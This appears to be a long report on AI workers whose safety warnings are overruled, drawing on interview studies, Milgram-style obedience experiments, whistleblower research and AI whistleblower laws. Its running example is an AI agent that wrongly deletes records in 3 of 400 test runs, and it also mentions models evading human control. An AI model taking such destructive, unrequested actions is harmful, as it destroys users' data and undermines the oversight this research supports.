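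The engineer in the release case should be in the easiest group, because an agent that deletes records has a bug. But the engineer asked for a delay, which affects the launch. A small fix might have a better chance, although managers reject those too. One engineer's manager wanted an app to track workers' locations at all times, even though most of them had installed it on their own phones. The engineer proposed turning off tracking when workers left the site. The manager agreed that constant tracking was wrong but rejected the fix as too much work.

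Some engineers persuaded managers by leaving ethics out of the argument. One researcher feared that a system for identifying faces would help surveillance. He told managers that the team was too small to build it, and they agreed to an easier system that checked whether two pictures showed the same person. But if the team later grew, managers might revive the original plan without knowing that anyone had objected to it.

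Refusal also worked sometimes. An engineer on hospital software told a manager that he would not put patients at risk by rushing an update, and that the manager would have to write him up or fire him. The managers reconsidered whether they needed the update. Other engineers pretended to comply. One who had to build a tool for getting past spam filters deliberately built it badly. That may have spared some people spam, but the same tactic would be dangerous on a product that people rely on, because nobody would know it was faulty.

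Those who resigned or turned down work had mixed results. One person who refused a contract saw the company hire somebody else, and felt it would have been more ethical to take the contract and do the job badly. Another was the only competent developer on a project and believed it would never launch without him. A contractor who quit heard that his client had then cancelled the work. These accounts fit the earlier point that a refusal has more effect when the person's skills are rare, though people who have given up a job have a motive to believe that doing so made a difference.

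### Launch dates, metrics and reorganisations

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, most of whom worked or had worked on making AI products more responsible, usually at large technology companies. These workers mostly found their colleagues friendly, but they seldom had the authority to require a change, so they had to rely on persuasion and on knowing the right people.

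Many respondents said that their main problem was a lack of support from senior leaders. Launch dates were another obstacle, because product managers controlled the time and money for extra checks and resisted recommendations that would delay a release. Product teams also tended to ask for an ethics review late, after they had trained the model. One reviewer thought that most of the resulting anger would disappear if teams asked at the design stage. The engineer in the release case, who found the fault ten days before launch, is at a disadvantage however good the warning is.

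Metrics also made the work harder, because companies judged teams and decided promotions by a few main numbers, such as revenue or monthly users. An intern called James in the study worked at a company that made money from user engagement. His team had to show that leaving a harmful feature alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down, and he never saw evidence that strong while he was there. Robert Lund faced a similar demand for proof the night before the Challenger launch.

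Engineers also complained that when an ethics worker recommended tools for checking a model's fairness, often nobody could tell them what score the model had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. The complaint was reasonable, because a team can't build to a standard that nobody has set. Decisions about whether to release a model lack a set standard too.

Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that ethics workers depended on. James had three different bosses in three months and couldn't find out which projects his predecessors had already tried. If an overruled engineer's manager had promised to watch the deletion logs, a reorganisation could move that manager to another team and bring in a successor who has never heard of the promise. The engineer's warning is more likely to survive such a change if it is in writing.

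Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director they call Siva, who had never consulted his company's fairness team. He said that small teams could not audit every product and that good management kept problems rare. His first point is fair, but the second is harder to accept because academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

Outside auditors get overruled as well. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms had made recommendations that nobody put into practice. This could happen even if organisations accepted most recommendations. If they rejected only one in five, an auditor who made eight would have about an 83% chance of seeing at least one rejected.

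### Who pays for objecting

In Widder and colleagues' survey, people who found it easier to act often had savings or no dependants. One interviewee had recently received life insurance money after his father died and no longer needed the salary. The engineer who quit over the insurance software had parents who promised to keep him from becoming homeless. One respondent's whole answer about what made it harder to act was "Money", and others said they had families to feed.

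Work visas create a similar dependence. An interviewee explained that Indian engineers on the American H-1B visa, which ties them to an employer, have to find another job quickly or leave the country when their job ends. They may have to take whatever is available. Contracts protect some people from dismissal but not from other retaliation. After one contractor raised a concern, a director told him that he could not be fired, but that the aid sector was small and his career in it was more or less over.

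These differences affect which warnings a company hears. In the earlier calculation, speaking out was worthwhile for an engineer with a moderate amount to lose if the warning had more than an 18% chance of being right. For an engineer facing severe retaliation, the chance had to be above 55%. Suppose two testers agree that a warning has a 40% chance of being right. By this calculation, the one with savings should speak and the one on a visa should stay silent, so the manager hears one objection and may think the other tester disagrees with it.

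Seniority helps people avoid work they object to. One respondent could move to another project because he was senior and had many to choose from. A junior engineer may not have that option. Some companies remove this difficulty with a rule, such as one that let any employee decline military projects.

The people Ali and colleagues interviewed thought the risk fell hardest on women and people of colour. Ayesha, a Black woman who had worked at several technology companies, said those who cared most about the work had often suffered discrimination and so felt they had to speak up. Several interviewees pointed to Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning. A white man whom the study calls Dave also felt exposed. He had started his company's work on AI ethics but left because he expected to be the first to see a serious problem and to have no protection when he reported it.

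Objecting can damage people's health too. The engineer who quit over the insurance software said an assignment had once distressed him so much that he threw up in the car park before work. Another interviewee spent several weeks in bed with depression after managers dismissed his concern. More recently, Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* cited a Financial Times report that several staff at Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests unreleased models, had gone on sick leave with stress. The causes included tight testing schedules and worry about how fast companies were deploying the technology. Their absence also harms the public, because there are few experienced testers to replace them.

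### Psychological safety and the limits of discussion

The management scholar Amy Edmondson defines psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can take risks with one another. On a team that has it, people can admit a mistake, ask a naive question or disagree with the boss without expecting to be punished or humiliated. It doesn't mean everyone is nice or the team agrees.

*Power and Play* (Widder, Dabbish and colleagues, 2024) examines what gives people a "license to critique", meaning the freedom to raise a concern that nobody had put on the agenda. Companies treat meetings about AI ethics as confidential, which makes them hard to observe, so the researchers recruited three teams from two companies and a group of activists, 16 people in all, and had each team play a card game. One card names an automated technology, such as food delivery, others add a user or an event,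 such as a blind customer or a swarm of locusts, and the players discuss what could go wrong. In separate interviews afterwards, 15 of the players compared the game with their usual meetings.

The game made the company teams notice how narrow their normal discussions were. At work, people could rule out a concern by calling it "out of scope", without having to argue that it was wrong. Engineers dismissed some dangers as edge cases that would never happen. Tight schedules encouraged this, as did the habit of looking for a technical fix, because a danger without one seemed to be nobody's job. A manager could likewise dismiss the three deletions in the release case as an edge case.

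The people in the room also affected how freely players spoke. One player said the game was easier because the boss wasn't there, and another because nothing said in it could affect next month's pay. A woman without an engineering background said that when an engineer with 20 years at the company seemed wrong, she wondered whether she was mistaken. She had also heard that she was "too negative" at work, and was saving her disagreements for what she felt most strongly about. The one team that played with its manager reported that everyone could speak freely. This may be because the team worked on ethics full time, or because its members were reluctant to say otherwise after playing with their manager.

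A pleasant workplace can make it harder to object. Several respondents to Widder and colleagues' survey found it difficult to raise a concern because the boss was friendly or the owners had tried to bond with the staff. One interviewee found it easier to escalate a concern when he worked from home, because he cared less about his manager's opinion. Good relations may therefore not be enough, and a team that wants to hear objections has to invite them.

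Silence in a meeting is poor evidence of what people think, so a manager who hears only what people say in meetings could be badly misinformed. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a study which found that AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns because they feared for their reputations. They may be more candid elsewhere. After Jacob Coxon resigned, one Anthropic employee wrote in a staff chat that Coxon had taken "the group chat public", according to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (The Irish Times, 2026).

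Psychological safety is more useful to an engineer who has not yet spoken up than to one whom a manager has already overruled. It might encourage the overruled engineer to object again, or a colleague to join in, but it can't give either of them authority over the release date. It is also a belief about one team, and the people who decide on promotions or visas may be outside that team. Vlasceanu's engineers lacked power as well as permission to speak, so training managers to listen would solve only part of their problem.

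### Where developers think responsibility lies

The sociologists Orr and Davis (2020), in *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners*, interviewed 21 AI developers in Australia. Seven worked mainly in universities, seven in government and seven in business. The researchers asked participants about their projects and how they made decisions, and let them define ethics themselves.

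All the participants thought ethics mattered, but they spread the responsibility for it widely. They looked to the law first. One explained that an organisation first asks whether a use of data is legal, and that ethics is "nice to think about" after that. They also relied on their employers' values, sometimes without knowing what these were. One person called their company highly ethical but couldn't remember what the letters in its motto stood for. Clients and executives set the goals, and one participant said that if a client's request was legal, the decision was ultimately the client's. Participants assigned part of the responsibility after release to users and to the machines themselves. One whose company supplied technology compared the work to making a gun that somebody else fires.

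The developers held themselves partly responsible because only they understood the technical choices. A consultant said that clients never brought up accountability because they didn't know enough about the algorithms to ask. This undermines the excuse that the client decided. A client who doesn't understand a danger can't weigh it, so the developer has a stronger duty to explain it. The manager in the release case has had that explanation and is therefore more answerable for the decision than a manager who had seen only a summary score.

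The participants were describing their work in general, and most were not defending themselves over a particular harm, so their answers are better evidence of how developers ordinarily think than of how they behave after a warning fails. But the answers show how easily the problem of many hands arises even when nobody is trying to escape blame, since each participant could name a real contribution that somebody else had made.

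Other interviews are more favourable to employers. *An AI ethics 'David and Goliath'* (Ryan, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2022) describes a study by Bernd Stahl and colleagues of 42 people who worked on AI. Most were aware of the ethical problems and said that their organisations already used measures such as guidelines or review boards. This is compatible with Vlasceanu's findings, since a company can have a review board that never stops anything. Ryan and colleagues also looked for earlier research on conflicts between AI workers' values and their employers', and judged only 17 of 441 publications relevant. They then held three workshops with 19 practitioners.

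*(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) proposes research into whether developers who rely on coding agents become less likely to notice ethical problems. It also suggests an experiment on whether phrases like "the agent decided" make people place less blame on the companies that sell and deploy agents. If they do, the wording of a warning would affect how much people blame those companies. "The agent deleted the records" is accurate, but a tester could add that the company gave the agent permission to delete files.

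### Who is missing from these studies

Few of the people in these studies work on the most advanced models, partly because of confidentiality. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people for 25 interviews, and many declined because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or because their company's lawyers advised against it. Four of those who agreed declined to be recorded. It is hard to know which way this biases the results. People with a grievance may be keener to take part, which would make companies look worse than they are, but those with the most serious concerns may be the least free to describe them.

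The Irish Times report drew on accounts from a dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Nine said staff at three of these companies had met to discuss what to do after the Hugging Face hack. Six said some workers were now urging top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards. These employees have more access to their leaders than most of the engineers in the academic studies, perhaps because their skills are scarce. They also spoke just after Coxon's resignation, when objecting had become much easier.

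The nonprofit Palisade Research recorded interviews with 22 people and has published 12, all with current or former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, the organisers acknowledge that they found people through their own contacts and that safety staff are over-represented. Only one of the 12 had worked at Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the danger. His colleague Mary Phuong told viewers to be suspicious of her because the company pays her.

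AIWI is running a survey, developed with Coventry University, to measure trust in internal reporting channels. It is open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. The questions cover what concerns people have, what stops them from speaking up and how their companies assess a concern. AIWI plans to publish a report but won't rank the companies. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI checks that they are genuine partly by asking about details that only an insider would know. AIWI promises not to collect metadata, yet it also describes monitoring "metadata on survey completion" to catch impostors. This discrepancy might deter cautious employees from taking part.

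Because the survey is open to anyone at six companies, AIWI will find it hard to calculate a response rate, and a low one can make a result almost meaningless. Smartmania cites a different survey, on the risks of AI, in which the research group AI Impacts received 1,489 answers from roughly a tenth of the people it contacted. Suppose a survey of company staff had the same response rate, and 60% of those who answered distrusted their internal channels. They would make up 6% of everyone invited. The 90% who didn't answer might all trust the channels or all distrust them, so the true figure could be anywhere from 6% to 96%. We would learn more by asking a small random sample and following up every refusal than by sharing an open link that most people ignore.

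Another difficulty, Widder and colleagues caution, is that people describing their own conduct may want to look good and may remember a danger as more obvious than it was. An engineer who argued with a manager three years ago could sincerely remember giving a clear warning when the email was as vague as Rockwell's message about the ice. Researchers could ask to see the email, but the employer usually owns it.

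The interviews and surveys include almost nothing from the managers who rejected the warnings. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (2025) surveyed 414 people in 43 countries, including managers, but only about ethical practice in general. Siva comes closest to giving a manager's side in the interviews, but nobody asked him about a warning he had rejected. We can't tell from the engineer's account whether the client who didn't care about the insurance boundary knew that a person would review every refusal or was simply careless. A study that asked both of them about the same argument might show which was true.

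## Experiments on obedience and reporting

Unlike interviewers, experimenters can watch what people do when someone in charge asks them to do something wrong, and can change one circumstance at a time to see whether it matters. They have mostly studied students and volunteers, usually in situations where the wrong is obvious. Their results are therefore a better guide to what makes dissent more likely than to how many engineers would dissent.

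### Milgram's obedience experiments

In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram, a psychologist then at Yale, recruited people for what he said was a study of memory (Milgram 1963). Each volunteer was told to give a learner in the next room an electric shock for every mistake, moving up a panel of 30 switches from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake, and the learner was an actor who made many mistakes and protested more and more. If the volunteer wanted to stop, the experimenter told him to go on.

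*Liberating Effects of Group Pressure* (Milgram, 1965) reports that 26 of 40 men acting alone under orders to give a learner increasing electric shocks went all the way to 450 volts. Men who could choose the voltage themselves went no higher than 82.5 volts on average, so the obedient men did not do it by inclination. One of them told an interviewer that he had said no at about 200 volts, but the experimenter had insisted. Because he carried on after being overruled, his objection did nothing for the learner.

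In another version, two more actors sat beside the volunteer and posed as fellow teachers. One walked out after the 150-volt shock and the other after 210 volts. This time 36 of the 40 volunteers refused to finish. Milgram ran about twenty versions of the experiment, and no other change weakened the experimenter's authority as much.

The points at which the men stopped suggest that most of the effect came from the second refusal. Before the second actor left, 13 of the 40 had stopped, compared with 8 by the same voltage among those who worked alone, a difference that chance could easily explain. Another 12 stopped as soon as the second actor left. *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009) also casts doubt on the power of a single ally. Burger repeated part of the experiment with 70 adults and ended it at 150 volts to spare them distress. Obedience was only slightly lower than in the 1960s, and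 people who had watched one other person refuse obeyed about as often as people who had not. Miller cautioned that Burger had staged the refusal differently from Milgram, so the reason for this result is unclear. In Solomon Asch's earlier experiments on judging the length of lines, one partner who gave the right answer greatly reduced conformity, but the pressure there came from other members of the group rather than from someone in charge.

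Of Milgram's 36 defiant volunteers, 27 said they would have stopped even without the actors. Only 14 of the 40 men who worked alone stopped, so about half of those 27 were probably mistaken. A colleague who joins an objection may sincerely believe that nobody influenced them.

Milgram also ran a version in which two actors obeyed throughout and disapproved if the volunteer wanted to leave. The number of volunteers who obeyed fully rose only from 26 to 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. He suggested that anyone open to such pressure had already given in to the experimenter. If the same is true at work, an engineer who persuades two colleagues to object gains much more than a manager does from two who agree.

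Milgram's figures need some caution. Decades later, the psychologist Gina Perry studied his archives and found that the experimenter had often pressed volunteers well beyond the script, and that many volunteers had doubted the shocks were real. Volunteers who suspected a trick had less reason to stop, so the experiment may overstate how many people would knowingly hurt someone. Such doubts don't easily explain why the number who obeyed fell from 26 to 4, although seeing two fellow teachers apparently shaken may have made the shocks more believable.

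### Students asked to promote a dangerous study

Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012), in *To defy or not to defy*, asked participants to write something misleading instead of giving shocks, a request that an engineer could well receive. An experimenter in Amsterdam told students, one at a time, that he had kept six people in complete isolation, that all of them had panicked, and that he had refused to release two who asked to stop. He now wanted to repeat this with students. He asked each participant to write an enthusiastic message persuading fellow students to volunteer, without mentioning the bad effects. He then left the participant alone in a room with a computer, a mailbox and forms for reporting the study anonymously to a research ethics committee.

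The researchers also described the situation to a separate group of students and asked them what they would do.

| | Complied | Refused | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| What 149 students did | 76.5% | 14.1% | 9.4% |
| What 138 others said they would do | 3.6% | 31.9% | 64.5% |
| What those 138 expected of an average student | 18.8% | 43.9% | 37.3% |

The students in the second group overestimated their own readiness to report by a factor of about seven. Part of the gap may arise because asking people what they would do hints that something is wrong. The students in the laboratory also knew that a committee was reviewing the study, and some may have trusted it to stop anything dangerous. But engineers can make the same assumption about a safety board that nobody has told about the problem. A tester who plans to speak up "if it gets serious" should not rely much on that plan, which is another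 reason to agree in advance on a threshold for reporting.

Refusing and reporting were quite separate acts. The 21 students who refused did not report the study, and the researchers thought many of them had lost interest by the time they could have seen the forms. Nine of the 14 who reported it had already written the message. A report to the committee was more useful to the students at risk than one missing advertisement. Similarly, an engineer who refuses to sign a safety statement has not yet told anyone who could stop the release.

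The researchers found no difference in personality between those who complied and those who didn't, but with only 35 students in the second group they could easily have missed one. Compliance is not always so high. In *Defying Unjust Authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010), only 30% of people obeyed throughout when ordered to make increasingly hostile remarks to another participant, perhaps because their victim was taking part in the same session. The Amsterdam students would not have to watch the volunteers suffer, and most engineers are similarly distant from their customers.

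*On the dynamics of disobedience* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2017) describes a later version of the experiment, which tested what makes refusal easier and involved 600 students in Palermo. When participants were alone with the experimenter, 21% refused to write the message, although 86% of students who only read about the situation predicted that they would refuse. When two other women in the room objected and refused, 76% of participants refused too. When the experimenter mentioned that the previous student had refused, 26% did. That is 5 points more than with no ally, but given the size of the groups, the true difference could be anywhere between about −7 and +17 points. So a colleague who objects aloud in the meeting probably helps an engineer more than news that somebody elsewhere has objected.

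If each of five testers, deciding alone, had a 21% chance of refusing a misleading task, there would be a 69% chance that at least one refused but only a 28% chance that at least two did. An overruled engineer has already objected, so the most useful next step may be to find one colleague who will raise the same objection in front of the others.

Two other changes raised the refusal rate. It reached 59% when writing the message would commit the students to a series of long meetings, and one student admitted that the research seemed valuable but the meetings didn't appeal. It was 42% among students who had just refused a professor's request to give false evidence against a colleague. Small refusals may make larger ones easier, which is a reason for an engineer to correct a misleading sentence even in a minor report.

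### Fairness, loyalty and framing

An engineer who appeals to an executive is also reporting a manager, who may be a friend. Philosophers dispute whether employees owe their company loyalty, but many employees feel loyal anyway, at least to one another. *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) tested how much this loyalty affects reporting.

"The Whistleblower's Dilemma and the Fairness–Loyalty Tradeoff" reports five studies. In two of them, people recruited online wrote a short essay on why fairness matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to report various offences, from taking a dollar out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. In the first of these studies, with 142 people, the fairness group averaged 4.98 and the loyalty group 4.47. In a repeat with 151 people, the averages were 4.67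 and 4.30. The essay topic made little difference when the offender was a stranger. When the offender was a close family member, the fairness group in the original study averaged 4.44 and the loyalty group 3.56.

Neither study included a group that wrote about a neutral topic, so the essays on fairness may have encouraged reporting or the essays on loyalty may have discouraged it. If the loyalty essays discouraged reporting, a company that often calls itself a family could suppress warnings by doing so, and adding the word "fairness" to its mission statement might not reverse the effect.

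These were also statements about imagined offences, and the Amsterdam study suggests that such statements are a poor guide to action. Waytz and colleagues came closer to testing real conduct. They had 157 online workers write about either fairness or loyalty among people doing their kind of work, then showed them a careless job that another worker had supposedly done. When asked whether that worker had broken the rules and should be barred from future studies, the fairness group averaged 4.36 out of 7 and the loyalty group 3.72. But the researchers had asked for the report, the target was a stranger, and reporting carried no risk.

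In a newspaper article about the research, Waytz and colleagues conceded that a five-minute writing task would not make government contractors leak secrets. They suggested that people who prize loyalty might see whistleblowing as loyalty to a larger group. Research by van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) supports a similar view, that would-be whistleblowers choose between loyalties as well as between loyalty and fairness. An engineer writing to an executive could apply this by presenting the delay as something the company owes its customers, without complaining about the manager.

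### Rewards, approval and protection

A company can change the consequences employees face for reporting more easily than it can change their values. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020) simulated small firms in a laboratory with 471 students. Each firm had a manager and two employees, who first did shared tasks meant to build some loyalty. The manager could then double the firm's fund by breaking the law, which benefited the employees but took money from six students who played the public.

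Each employee decided in advance whether to report a manager who broke the law. A report cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7. In some sessions the employee also received a $5 reward, and in some sessions the public could send the whistleblower a smiling or frowning face. The researchers also varied whether the public knew that the lawbreaking had cost it money. Overall, 33% of the 206 employees chose to report.

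| | Neither | Reward only | Public judgment only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of its loss | 19% | 59% | 9% | 40% |
| Public aware of its loss | 23% | 21% | 18% | 57% |

A reward raised reporting in three of the four comparisons. Public judgment seems to have discouraged employees from reporting when the public didn't know it had lost anything, perhaps because they expected disapproval. When the public did know, judgment increased reporting only when combined with a reward. Each figure is based on 20 to 34 employees, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

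The customers in the release case don't know about the deletions, which puts the engineer in the upper row for now. But going public would tell them what they stand to lose. An engineer who fears looking like a troublemaker may therefore be picturing the reaction of people who haven't yet heard the reason for the complaint.

Payment can also discourage people from reporting. Fiorin's *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* describes a field experiment in which employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education were asked to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance. Offering payment could backfire because people disliked being paid to harm others. An engineer who reports a dangerous product mainly wants to change a decision, so that objection is weaker, but it may return if the manager is likely to be dismissed. Government reward programmes pay far larger sums than either experiment did, so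 their effects could differ.

Schmolke and Utikal (2016) found that fines for staying silent raised reporting most, but a simple command to report also raised it. An AI company could issue such a command at almost no cost by making it part of a tester's job to send every unexplained deletion to a safety board. Schmolke and Utikal also found that insiders hurt by the misconduct reported it more often than those who had profited from it. Staff who own shares in the company are more like those who profited.

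Protection from retaliation has had mixed results. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) describes an experiment in which protection led to more reports but not to the expected improvement in detecting or deterring misconduct, partly because of unfounded reports. *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection* (Wallmeier, 2023) found signs that protection could deter wrongdoing but also damage cooperation between managers and employees. According to the magazine CFO, James Wainberg and Stephen Perreault found that vividly worded promises of protection from retaliation made reporting seem riskier, apparently because they brought examples of retaliation to mind. Engineers may deserve protection whether or not it improves detection, but these results suggest that a company should also have someone with the time and skill to check the reports it receives.

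### Disputed risks and familiar managers

The Palermo experimenter told students that his career mattered more to him than a person's safety. The manager in the release case has said only that the tests are unrealistic, which might be true. A student who complied in Palermo went along with an obvious wrong, but an engineer who complies may have found the manager's argument convincing. We therefore can't use the 76.5% from Amsterdam to estimate how many engineers give in against their better judgment. Researchers could make a better estimate by giving professional testers the report of 3 deletions in 400 runs, having a manager reject it, and varying whether a colleague backs the warning.

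Knowing the manager could make dissent harder or easier. In the original essay study by Waytz and colleagues, average willingness to report fell from 5.42 for a stranger to 4.31 for a friend. But the Amsterdam students had only ten minutes to think and nobody to consult. An engineer with ten days can ask the manager for reasons, check them, and look for allies.

Laboratory whistleblowers also risk much less than real ones. A participant could lose $2.50, whereas *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri, 2026) found that whistleblowing had harmed careers in 43% to 57% of real cases. An incentive of a few dollars that influences a student may have no effect on someone with a mortgage.

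Milgram's volunteers knew nothing about electric shocks or memory research, so it was partly reasonable for them to trust the scientist in charge. The tester in the release case, however, has watched the agent fail and probably understands the tests better than the manager does. The tester therefore has stronger grounds for resisting than the volunteers had, and the manager has a reason to ask more questions before deciding.

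## Laws, company procedures and what past whistleblowers needed

To advise governments on designing an office that receives warnings about AI, Beri and a co-author, Mauricio Baker, studied people who had reported real wrongdoing. They picked 30 whistleblowers at random from two public lists, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. For each case, they read for between 90 minutes and three hours, mostly interviews and press reports, to fill in 58 fields, such as whom the person told first and what might have held them back. Many of the results are ranges because there was too little evidence to fill in some fields for some cases.

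### What the 30 whistleblowers had in common

At least 87% of the whistleblowers seem to have acted partly for moral reasons, and at least a third also had a grudge. Money played a part in 27% of cases, although only four people used a legal process that could have paid them. At least 43% had to overcome a fear of retaliation, and at least 47% had to overcome a fear of losing standing among the people around them. At least 40% had to overcome doubt that anyone would act on the report, which a law against retaliation does little to address.

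Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, and two of those four lost it. Beri and Baker suspect the true share of whistleblowers who seek anonymity is higher, since anonymous sources make less memorable news stories. They also think many whistleblowers were too distressed to plan well, so they recommend that an AI whistleblower office include advisers who can tell people whether they have reasonable grounds for a report. Such advice would suit the engineer in the release case, who has a worrying test result and doesn't know whether any law covers it.

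They also recommend rewards, possibly above the 10% to 30% of a fine that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays for tips about financial misconduct. But an engineer can't count on the money. In the 2024 financial year the SEC received about 24,980 tips and gave awards to 47 people, or roughly one for every 530 tips. Its whistleblower office has 30 to 50 staff, so each would have to handle 500 to 830 tips a year. An engineer would also get nothing if the company had broken no law, because there would be no fine to share.

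The sample contains only people who spoke up and whose reports had some effect, so it can't show why they spoke when others didn't. If 87% of their silent colleagues also cared about right and wrong, moral concern would not explain who reports. Half of the 30 first told somebody inside the organisation, and at least 83% eventually told an outsider. These figures may overstate how often internal channels fail, because someone whose manager fixed the problem immediately would probably not be on either list. At least 17 of the 30 suffered retaliation, but the sample is so small that, even if it were random, this result would be consistent with a rate anywhere from 37% to 75%.

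### Dangers that break no law

The most common wrongs in the 30 cases were fraud and safety violations, which the law usually forbids already. AI engineers often worry about risks that are still legal. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, and that the risks the signers feared were not yet illegal. In the release case, no law limits the number of wrongful deletions in 400 test runs.

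In the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence," 13 current and former employees of AI companies asked the companies to set up anonymous reporting, support open criticism, stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, and not retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, and four of those six still worked at OpenAI.

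The letter followed a dispute, described in AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, about the agreements OpenAI asked departing staff to sign. The agreements barred former employees from ever criticising the company and from revealing that they existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused and said so online in May 2024. Within a week, the news site Vox had published an investigation of the agreements.

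OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said he had not known that the company could take back shares. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved the provisions that allowed this. OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled anyone's shares and would not, released most of them from the ban on criticism, and dropped the ban from its standard exit agreement. Anthropic removed similar terms from its severance agreements that summer. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed the OpenAI agreements, though only five have said publicly that OpenAI released them.

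Public pressure changed the contracts within days, but a company that drops a clause voluntarily can bring it back, and another company can write a similar one. The signers therefore had reason to want a law as well.

### California's SB 53

California passed the first American state law specifically protecting AI whistleblowers. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", companies that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) lets certain employees report a danger even if nobody has broken a law. The danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model evading human control, committing a cyberattack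 or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction.

An engineer would struggle to show that a new risk meets this high threshold. A danger to exactly 50 people would not meet it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an assessment by legal researchers, points out that a model that threatened hundreds of people at different times might not either, because the deaths would not arise from one incident.

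Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they report such dangers. LawAI thinks this probably includes most people whose work relates to safety, but a court could read it more narrowly. Contractors are not protected, although companies often hire them to test models. An earlier draft protected contractors, according to a California Assembly analysis. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the protections after opponents objected.

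Another part of SB 53 may be more useful to an overruled engineer. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then follow it. Failing to follow it is illegal, and California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of the law to a government agency. An engineer whose manager skips a test that the framework requires needs only reasonable cause to believe that the company didn't follow the framework, and doesn't have to estimate how many people might die.

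An employee who sues for retaliation under SB 53 only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. This burden of proof matters in disputes like the one over OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers, where the company holds most of the evidence about its own motives. A court can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues.

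The fine for retaliation is small, at up to $10,000 per violation according to LawAI, whereas a large developer that fails to publish a required document can face a penalty of up to $1 million. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $10,000 is 0.002% of that revenue. The threat of a lawsuit for damages is a stronger deterrent, but only if the engineer can afford to bring one.

### New York, the European Union and Congress

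New York's general labour law protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who report a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. It has no casualty threshold, and LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can qualify. The law also protects people who refuse to take part in the dangerous activity, so it would have covered an engineer in McDonald's position. Employees must usually make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, but they can skip this step if the danger is imminent or the employer is likely to destroy evidence.

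The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a wider group, including contractors, job applicants, and colleagues or relatives who might face retaliation for the whistleblower's report. The protection for relatives could matter to couples who both work in AI. The report must concern an actual or likely breach of EU law in an area the directive lists. Since August 2026, the directive has also covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The EU had already opened a secure online tool for reporting them, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

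The directive is the only one of these laws that plainly protects some disclosures to the press. Employees may go public if they have reported to the authorities and received no adequate response within the time limit, usually three months. They may do so sooner if the public faces imminent danger, or if the authorities would probably retaliate or do nothing.

The U.S. Congress has not passed a federal equivalent. Three Republican and three Democratic senators, led by Chuck Grassley, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, but the bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The House is considering a broader plan, and a June draft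 of it, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), included a section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers. The draft has since been split into separate bills. One of these would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). An engineer in California could therefore gain federal protection and lose some state protection at about the same time.

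| Law | Who can report | Dangers that count if no law is broken | Where reports can go | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Damages, court orders, legal fees |
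| New York labour law | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Managers first, then public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay, penalty of up to $10,000 |
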